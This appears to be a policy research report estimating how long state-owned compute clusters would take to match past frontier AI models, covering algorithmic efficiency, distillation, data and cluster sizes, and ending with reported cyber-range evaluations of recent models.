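They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved little. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 and a better optimiser by a factor of 1.67, while the choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

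The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components suggests that a model without any of them would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. Including published estimates for better datasets, tokenisers and other changes that are hard to test at this size brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain implied by the familiar threefold rate.

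Much of the missing gain appeared when the group trained both designs at a range of sizes. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they found that loss fell with compute C as

transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's loss curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute saving proportional to C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so the saving grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated saving from switching from LSTMs to early transformers is a factor of 352.

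The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised them to increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that both should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results in small runs but different results in large ones.

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the log gain |
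|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the savings multiply. Together, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain.

If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing but the size of their models, their advantage over LSTMs would still have grown every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the usual method counts this growth as new algorithmic progress, and that the resulting eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of growing transformers of one fixed design. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared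 with a slightly simpler transformer.

When the owner of a fixed-size cluster adopts the new design, the cluster gets the compute saving available at its scale. That saving then stays the same, while leading developers save more from the same design as they train with more compute.

### Progress at constant compute

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023 for training runs that stayed at 10^16 FLOP, less than chips would have gained from Moore's law in ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using an earlier version of the paper, which had higher totals. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when training compute grew over the period, but only 155-fold when it stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so later progress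 at that scale was much slower.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured efficiency gains without extrapolating. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest recipe and dataset together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

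Another comparison holds capability constant instead of compute. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open project, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. A cluster with old chips could also have achieved the remaining factor of 100.

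| What stayed constant | Period | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP, text prediction | 2012–2023 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 10^18 FLOP, text prediction | 2017–2025 | 155 | 1.9 |
| 10^19 FLOP, easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2's score, without hardware gains | 2019–2026 | 100 | 1.9 |

These figures are all well below 3, but they come from tiny models and mostly leave out post-training.

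*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks at much larger models after post-training. It uses thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, this limit barely moved from one period to the next. It also held for most of the 2,400 further models tested, some released as late as March 2026. The main exception was difficult mathematics, where the limit kept rising, mostly for models with a lot of compute.

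Small models did improve greatly over the same years. The estimated upper limit on the score of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test. But developers have trained small models on increasing amounts of data, so a later model of the same size may have used far more compute. The owner of a fixed-size cluster could do the same only by devoting more of its compute to smaller models.

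Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a higher rate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using a regression on 809 models. They estimated that methods shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, with all of the gain in the first half of the period. When they fitted the major developers' larger and smaller models separately, the coefficients implied that shared progress was worth a factor of about 50 for the larger models but less than 2 for the smaller ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. This is consistent with scale-dependent gains, but each group had only 61 models, and errors in the estimated compute of the largest models would exaggerate the contrast.

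Ho, Denain and colleagues found faster progress among models with roughly equal training compute. Their estimate of g was about 11 in the median case and about 3 near the reference cluster's scale. Their scores include gains from post-training and from using other developers' models, which the experiments on small models exclude. A g of 3 therefore looks somewhat optimistic for a cluster without access to new models, and 2 is a reasonable slow case.

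### From small experiments to a national cluster

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. By the six-times rule, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which the reference cluster could perform in a twentieth of a second. The total of 3,360 comes from extending the fitted curves by almost five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the exponents become large over that distance. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still agreed with the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. With better tuning, LSTMs might also scale better than they did in these experiments, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time on large LSTMs.

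Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the extrapolation heroic but finds the main idea plausible. Ho hesitates because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than a steeper curve does.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates how much the gains depend on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two later studies that put the saving at 7-fold with 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold with 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the saving grows with compute.

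*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already divided innovations into those that help at every scale (compute-independent) and those that need a lot of compute (compute-dependent). Among the compute-dependent innovations, it estimated from published results that the transformer saves 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts 7- to 11-fold. Layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, both compute-independent, save about 1.7-fold each.

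They also tested some innovations on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, almost doubled the compute needed by the smaller model but made little difference to the larger one. Three supposedly compute-independent changes together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold for the smaller model but only 1.8-fold for the larger. A method's value can evidently fall as well as rise with scale, but results from two sizes so close together are weak evidence about a run of 10^25 FLOP.

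A national cluster is already large enough to benefit fully from the transformer and from balanced data, since the reference cluster's 90-day run is over 2,000 times larger than the 2023 budget in the reconstruction. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, rebalancing would cut the compute such a run needs by a factor of about 76 instead of 3.7.

The cluster's disadvantage is with future innovations. If a new design improved on the transformer the way the transformer improved on the LSTM, a leader with 20 times the cluster's compute would get an efficiency gain about three times as large (20^0.39 ≈ 3.2). If the leader gained tenfold, the cluster would gain about threefold. The cluster would still make progress, but the difference would widen as the leader's compute kept growing.

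Nobody has properly measured how much the gains from post-training depend on scale. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, probably works badly below a certain scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. A national cluster is probably large enough, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained this way, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, about an eighth of the reference run's compute.

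### Better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, though changes to the algorithms themselves have recently begun to contribute more. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but now they process text heavily, generate synthetic examples and pay experts to write new material.

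Patel and Han found that, between 2019 and 2025, changing only the dataset made training 12 times as efficient, and changing only the model recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The datasets were public, so a state laboratory could have had the full 12-fold gain without buying more chips.

The gain may be smaller on a large cluster. Careful filtering helps a small model a great deal because it has little room for useless text, but a large model can learn from good data even when it is mixed with poor data. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times. That can be worse than using more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han add that most of their datasets are selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to what more careful selection can gain.

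They did not test synthetic data or expert-written material. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data and keep much of it private. A state can read about a training method in a paper, but it would have to buy or produce comparable data itself.

### Distillation and the need for a stronger model

In one well-documented case of distillation, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Ho compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and a science test, GPQA, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

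| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is almost as good as R1 on MATH but far behind on the other two tests. Distillation seems to save several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute if measured only on MATH, but the saving on GPQA is only severalfold. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

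The extra training needs only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, and the reference cluster could train the 32-billion-parameter student on them in a little over three minutes. But the Qwen models had already been through ordinary pre-training, which takes far more compute. A state that had to do its own pre-training would save much less than this last step suggests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes trying to reach the same result without a teacher model. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the distilled model of the same size beat it on every benchmark. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained this way need enormous computing power and may still fall short of distilled ones. It also concluded that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

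A fixed-size cluster that relies on distillation therefore needs other developers to keep producing better teacher models. If they stopped training larger models, or stopped letting outsiders see the outputs, the cluster could still learn what remained to be learned from existing models, but after that it would have only the slower gains from algorithms and data. But restricting access is not easy. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens that way, 25 times what the models distilled from R1 needed.

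### Secrecy and copying

Some efficiency gains are specific to particular companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's methods make compute about 60 times as effective as those of a typical small developer, while DeepSeek's make it only 2.3 times as effective. Microsoft specialised in small models, which take little compute to experiment on repeatedly. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

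Private methods also account for much of the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. Shared progress and private methods contributed about equally. A state laboratory with only the shared methods would have cut its compute needs perhaps sevenfold instead of 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

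Copying can still be quick once others know something is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies had their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

Ho nevertheless doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Even a company that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance in the meantime. Copying also takes many experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can learn from everything the leaders publish, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A fixed-size cluster would have to divide its time in the same way, so it could not devote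 the reference run's 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to final training every 90 days.

Gains made elsewhere reach the cluster late because of secrecy and the cost of copying. A state that only wants to match a past frontier model can wait for them, because researchers change jobs and companies eventually publish or rediscover one another's methods.

### How much compute innovation takes

A state could also look for new methods itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing power finding new methods has taken in the past. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total FLOP and the hardware used in the experiments in each original paper.

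| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a tokeniser) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^13 |
| FlashAttention (faster attention) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| ZeRO (training across many chips) | Negligible | 5 × 10^16 |

Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even the transformer, whose benefits depend heavily on scale, came from experiments that the reference cluster could repeat in ten seconds.

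The estimates exclude failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, post-training, and anything companies keep secret. Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, although a few changes produced most of the gain. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total needed for each has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and roughly 1,000 H100s. A 10,000-chip cluster could still do that work in about three days, but a hidden cluster of 16 chips could not do it in any useful time.

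Researchers may need experiments on that scale to recognise the most valuable ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that looks useless in a small model can be excellent in a large one. Henry Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, estimates in a piece for Epoch AI that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson accepts part of this, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s. Most academic groups can't afford that, but a national cluster could run many such experiments at once.

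Scale dependence also affects the case for restricting research. Forethought argues that if most gains need growing compute, a hard cap on training runs would remain effective for longer than MIRI's threefold rate implies, and governments would have less reason to ban research into algorithms. This is consistent with Barnett's results, because people working under a cap could still discover many new methods but might gain less from each.

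Past gains may have favoured large runs simply because compute was growing and researchers looked for methods that would use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might keep finding algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects a similar shift under strict caps. But if only one country's cluster stopped growing, its own researchers would have to do most of this work, because the leading developers would still have reason to look for methods that bring gains at larger scales.

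## How long a national cluster needs to match a past frontier model

A national cluster can match a past frontier model once the compute needed to train one has fallen to what the cluster can perform in a single run. If the original model took F FLOP and the cluster's run provides R FLOP, the formula for MIRI's danger level puts that date at

W = log(F / R) / log g

years after the model's release.

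| Frontier run compared with the cluster's | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times larger | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times larger | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

These waiting times, and the later ones for real clusters, are this report's own calculations, not published findings. They assume that g stays constant over time and across run sizes, that the cluster's owner can use the best methods as soon as anyone has them, and that the whole cluster is used for one run. A g of 10 suits a cluster with access to other developers' models and methods, and a g of 3 suits one without it. A g of 2 is more realistic if many future gains help only larger runs.

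The wait grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so it is more sensitive to g than to a moderate error in a chip count.

Training time is added to W. A longer run provides more compute, so it can start earlier, when training methods are less efficient, but it takes longer to finish. The model is ready soonest if the run lasts 1 / ln g years (ln is the natural logarithm), which is about 11 months at g = 3 and five months at g = 10. Compared with a 90-day run, this length saves six months at g = 3 but only three weeks at g = 10.

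### When the frontier keeps moving

W applies to a single model, and leading developers go on to train larger ones. Suppose their largest run grows h-fold a year. A model released s years from now then takes F × h^s FLOP at release. At a date T years from now, that model is T − s years old, and the compute needed to match it has fallen by a factor of g^(T − s). Setting the remainder equal to R gives the cluster's lag, meaning the age of the newest frontier model it can match:

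lag = (log(F / R) + T × log h) / (log g + log h)

The lag grows by log h / (log g + log h) years each year. At h = 4 and g = 3 this is 0.56, so although the cluster trains better models every year, it covers only 0.44 years of frontier progress each year.

| Yearly growth of frontier runs (h) | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
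| 4 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

If h = 4 and g = 3, a cluster with a hundredth of the frontier's compute has to wait 4.2 years to match a model released today, but its lag is only 1.9 years because it can already match the leading models from that long ago. Those models took a thirteenth of the compute that today's do, and the compute needed to match them has since fallen almost eightfold.

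It has become less certain how fast frontier training runs are growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The latest runs suggest slower growth, of roughly threefold a year. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, at nearly 10^27. Growth is also uneven. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, Epoch AI explains, OpenAI had decided to expand post-training instead.

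Astra's figure is an estimate, because OpenAI does not publish its training compute, but it fits what is known about the hardware. OpenAI said the run was its largest and used more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, which each perform about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about 130 days to perform 10^27 FLOP.

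PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, which means it grows 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An h of 4 is a reasonable middle value for the next few years.

Frontier training compute probably won't keep growing this fast. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that growth in the world's AI computing capacity, measured by power, will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031 because of bottlenecks in chip production. Frontier runs can outgrow total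 capacity for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. If frontier training compute also grew 1.25-fold a year (h = 1.25), a fixed-size cluster would fall behind by only one or two months a year, though it would fall behind faster if the slowdown in compute also slowed the discovery of better methods.

### National clusters in operation

Four clusters already running range from fewer than 500 chips to more than 23,000. Poland's Helios has 440 GH200 chips and 24 H100s, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The index also lists Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. Switzerland's Alps has 10,752 GH200s. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, which treats published chip counts for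 national supercomputers as exact.

The waits below assume a 90-day run at 40% utilisation on every chip. The first number in each range is for g = 10 and the second for g = 3.

| Cluster | 90-day run | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grok-3 (February 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2–2.4 years | 2.5–5.3 years | 2.8–6.0 years |
| Abu Dhabi | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | None | 1.2–2.5 years | 1.6–3.3 years |
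| Alps | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | 1.1–2.4 years | 1.5–3.1 years |
| JUPITER | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | None | 0.8–1.7 years | 1.1–2.4 years |

"None" means that one training run on the cluster would use more compute than GPT-4 took, so the owner could match GPT-4 without any efficiency gain. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates that estimate as high-precision, but its figure for GPT-4 is low-precision. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are typically off by a factor of about 2.2. An error of that size would shift the calculated wait by four months at g = 10 and almost nine months at g = 3.

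On these assumptions, Alps could match Astra between early 2028 and late 2029, or in the second half of 2031 if g = 2. At h = 4, Alps was 0.9 to 1.4 years behind the frontier in September 2026 and would be 2.8 to 4.2 years behind five years later. At the slower rate, which gives the longer lags, Alps would advance over those five years from the frontier of spring 2025 to that of mid-2027.

The lag formula assumes that the compute used for frontier runs grows smoothly, but individual models can be far from the trend. Grok-3 used about four times the compute that a smooth fourfold trend ending at Astra would imply for its date. Alps will therefore be able to match Grok-3 later than it can match most models released around the same time, unless Grok-3's developers used their compute inefficiently, as many people suspect.

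National clusters are small compared with the sites leading developers use. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Alps could do one and a half in the same time.

### Announced clusters

Governments have announced much larger systems. On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press listed three that were still being installed or planned: 110,000 Blackwell chips for two machines at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, 260,000 for a South Korean national programme, and up to 600,000 for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. If each worked as a single cluster, which is doubtful for a whole national programme, 90-day runs would provide about 7.7 × 10^26, 1.8 × 10^27 and 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP respectively. The two largest could exceed Astra's training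 compute without waiting for compute requirements to fall.

But Astra will be a past frontier model by the time these clusters run. Epoch AI estimates that large data centres take about two years to build. If frontier runs keep growing fourfold a year, the largest in September 2028 would take 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, 21 times what the two Argonne machines could perform together. Their gap to the frontier would then be between those of JUPITER and Alps today. HUMAIN would be only about a factor of four behind and could match the newest model in 7 to 15 months.

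Many announced chips may arrive late or never. Air Street Press counts about 100,000 of Nvidia's combined Grace-Blackwell processors in use, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced. It also warns that ordering chips is not the same as having a cluster, and that a cluster's capacity is not always available.

### A check against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because its developer matched past frontier models on a modest budget and published the chip-hours. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The reported cost of $5.6 million equals $2 per chip-hour, roughly a rental price. On the about 2,000 chips that DeepSeek used, the run would have lasted 58 days.

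Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies that DeepSeek's chips ran at a third of their 16-bit peak, so the 40% assumed for national clusters is slightly high. At DeepSeek's pace per chip, the same run would take five days on JUPITER, 11 days on Alps and about eight months on Helios. A state that already owns such a cluster would mainly pay for electricity and give up whatever research would otherwise have been run on the chips.

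GPT-4 took 6.4 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. For that gap, the formula gives a wait of 10 months at g = 10 and 20 months at g = 3. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, but this is only an upper limit on the wait, so the close match with g = 3 doesn't rule out a faster rate. A developer with the same compute might have matched GPT-4 earlier, and DeepSeek-V3 may have been better than GPT-4.

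Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B leads to the opposite conclusion. Llama took 11.5 times as much compute to train, so the formula gives a wait of 13 months at g = 10 and 27 months at g = 3. The actual wait was about five months, shorter than the seven and a half months the formula gives even at g = 50. This is partly because DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, which Meta did not use.

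The two comparisons suggest that a developer as skilled as DeepSeek could match past frontier models within the waits calculated for national clusters. They don't show that a typical state laboratory could do the same.

### The world distribution of compute

Most states start from a small share of the world's chips. CNAS says that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. That figure comes from the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, which is far from complete and gives the United States about 75% and China 15% in 2025. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at about 5%. It puts China's at around 11% by electrical power but only about 5% by computing speed, because Chinese chips use more energy for the same work.

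These shares are based on where the chips are, not who controls them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, around 160 times the size of Alps, though it owned very few of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government with few chips of its own may also be able to direct those of private companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If the Chinese government took over the whole site for one 90-day training run, it could match Astra 7 to 15 months after Astra's release.

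CNAS counts 185 state AI projects, of which 59% involve infrastructure, 32% models and 9% data, with some projects in more than one group. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The number of projects that train a model from scratch, below the frontier, more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, to 21.

Investment is much more concentrated than the projects are. The top ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, disclosed totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. At about $31,000 per H100, $300 million buys fewer than 10,000 chips, even before paying for buildings and networks. A cluster the size of Alps is therefore close to the most that many governments could afford on their current budgets. Even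 the disclosed totals may overstate what exists, because CNAS combines plans, signed contracts and money already spent.

### Expanding and replacing the chips

Few governments will leave a cluster unchanged for a decade. If its computing power grows r-fold a year, the wait becomes

log(F / R) / (log g + log r)

and the lag grows by (log h − log r) / (log g + log h) years each year. To stop falling behind, a state would have to expand its cluster as fast as the leaders expand their runs.

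So far, states have not done that. The total computing power of public-sector clusters has grown 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private ones, according to Pilz, Rahman and colleagues in *GPU Clusters*. At r = 1.8 and g = 3, the wait to match a model that took 100 times the cluster's compute falls from 4.2 years to 2.7. A state that expanded at this rate would still fall further behind, but at h = 4 its lag would grow by 0.32 years each year instead of 0.56.

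Replacing the cluster also helps, because the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that trend continued, a government that replaced its cluster after five years, at the original price, would get about seven times the computing power. At g = 3, that increase is equivalent to 1.8 years of efficiency gains.

Most governments depend on foreign suppliers for those chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and CNAS doubts that any project outside China could soon be wholly independent of American technology. Export controls could therefore stop a national cluster from growing, but it would still benefit from efficiency gains as long as other countries' research and models remained available.

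### Shared use, utilisation and skill

National clusters usually serve many people. Poland allocates time on Helios to its research community, and France allocates time on its national supercomputer Adastra to academic and industrial users. A new cluster at the University of Cape Town is meant to have about 300 users from at least five institutions by its third year. If a training project gets only a tenth of a cluster's chip-hours, the wait is 2.1 years longer at g = 3 and one year longer at g = 10.

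Training Apertus took less than a fifth of the compute that all of Alps could provide in 90 days. With runs of that size, the wait for Astra would be 2.2 to 4.6 years instead of 1.5 to 3.1. Leading developers also divide their chips among different uses. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final runs. But OpenAI can give a new model priority, whereas the operator of a public cluster may have to take chips away from climate scientists to do the same.

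Utilisation can also be lower than 40%. South Korea's SK Telecom trained the language model A.X K1 under a government programme, using between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days. It trained the model, which has 33 billion parameters active for each token, on roughly 10 trillion tokens. That is 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-times rule, or 21–31% of the chips' 16-bit peak. SK Telecom used 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak, so utilisation was even lower. Some clusters also lack the fast networks that large training runs need, because their owners built them for other work. Halving utilisation from 40% to 20% adds seven and a half months to the wait at g = 3 and three and a half at g = 10.

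A less skilled laboratory whose methods are two years behind the best has to wait two years longer, whatever g is. The delay could be considerable, since at g = 3 the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same company equals 3.4 years of progress.

A state can have enough chips long before anyone knows how to use them, as the US government's Summit cluster shows. In 2019, Summit could have performed about 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, half of what GPT-4 later took. OpenAI's GPT-2, released that year, took 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a two-thousandth of what Summit could have performed. According to Pilz and colleagues, scientists mainly used such early machines for research rather than large training runs. A state can now learn far more from published methods than it could in 2019, but it still needs people who can apply them. CNAS assesses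 that very few countries have enough chips, data, skilled people and money to compete at the frontier. Governments with model projects usually adapt an open-weight model instead, which gives them a past frontier model, or something close to one, without waiting for training to require less compute.

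## Whether a past frontier model trained by a state adds danger

Most governments can adapt an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, so the date when a national cluster could match a past frontier model is a poor guide to danger by itself. The danger also depends on how much harm the model could do, how much better it is than models the state can already download, and how far defences have improved since a frontier developer first reached that level. MIRI focuses mostly on the harm because it thinks some capabilities are catastrophic whenever they arrive. But even a harmful model adds little danger if the state can already download a better one or if its targets have become hard to attack.

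### What such a model could do

Cyber capability is the easiest to measure, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish and see whether it succeeds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a series of these networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one of them, a small, weakly defended network, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

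AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
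|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Its chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

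AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user of Astra could do. But testing without safeguards is the right way to assess a state's own model, because the state decides which requests its model refuses.

In other ways the test was easier than attacking a real company. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. Even so, AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which matters for states that already employ skilled hackers.

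Some targets still seem out of reach. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

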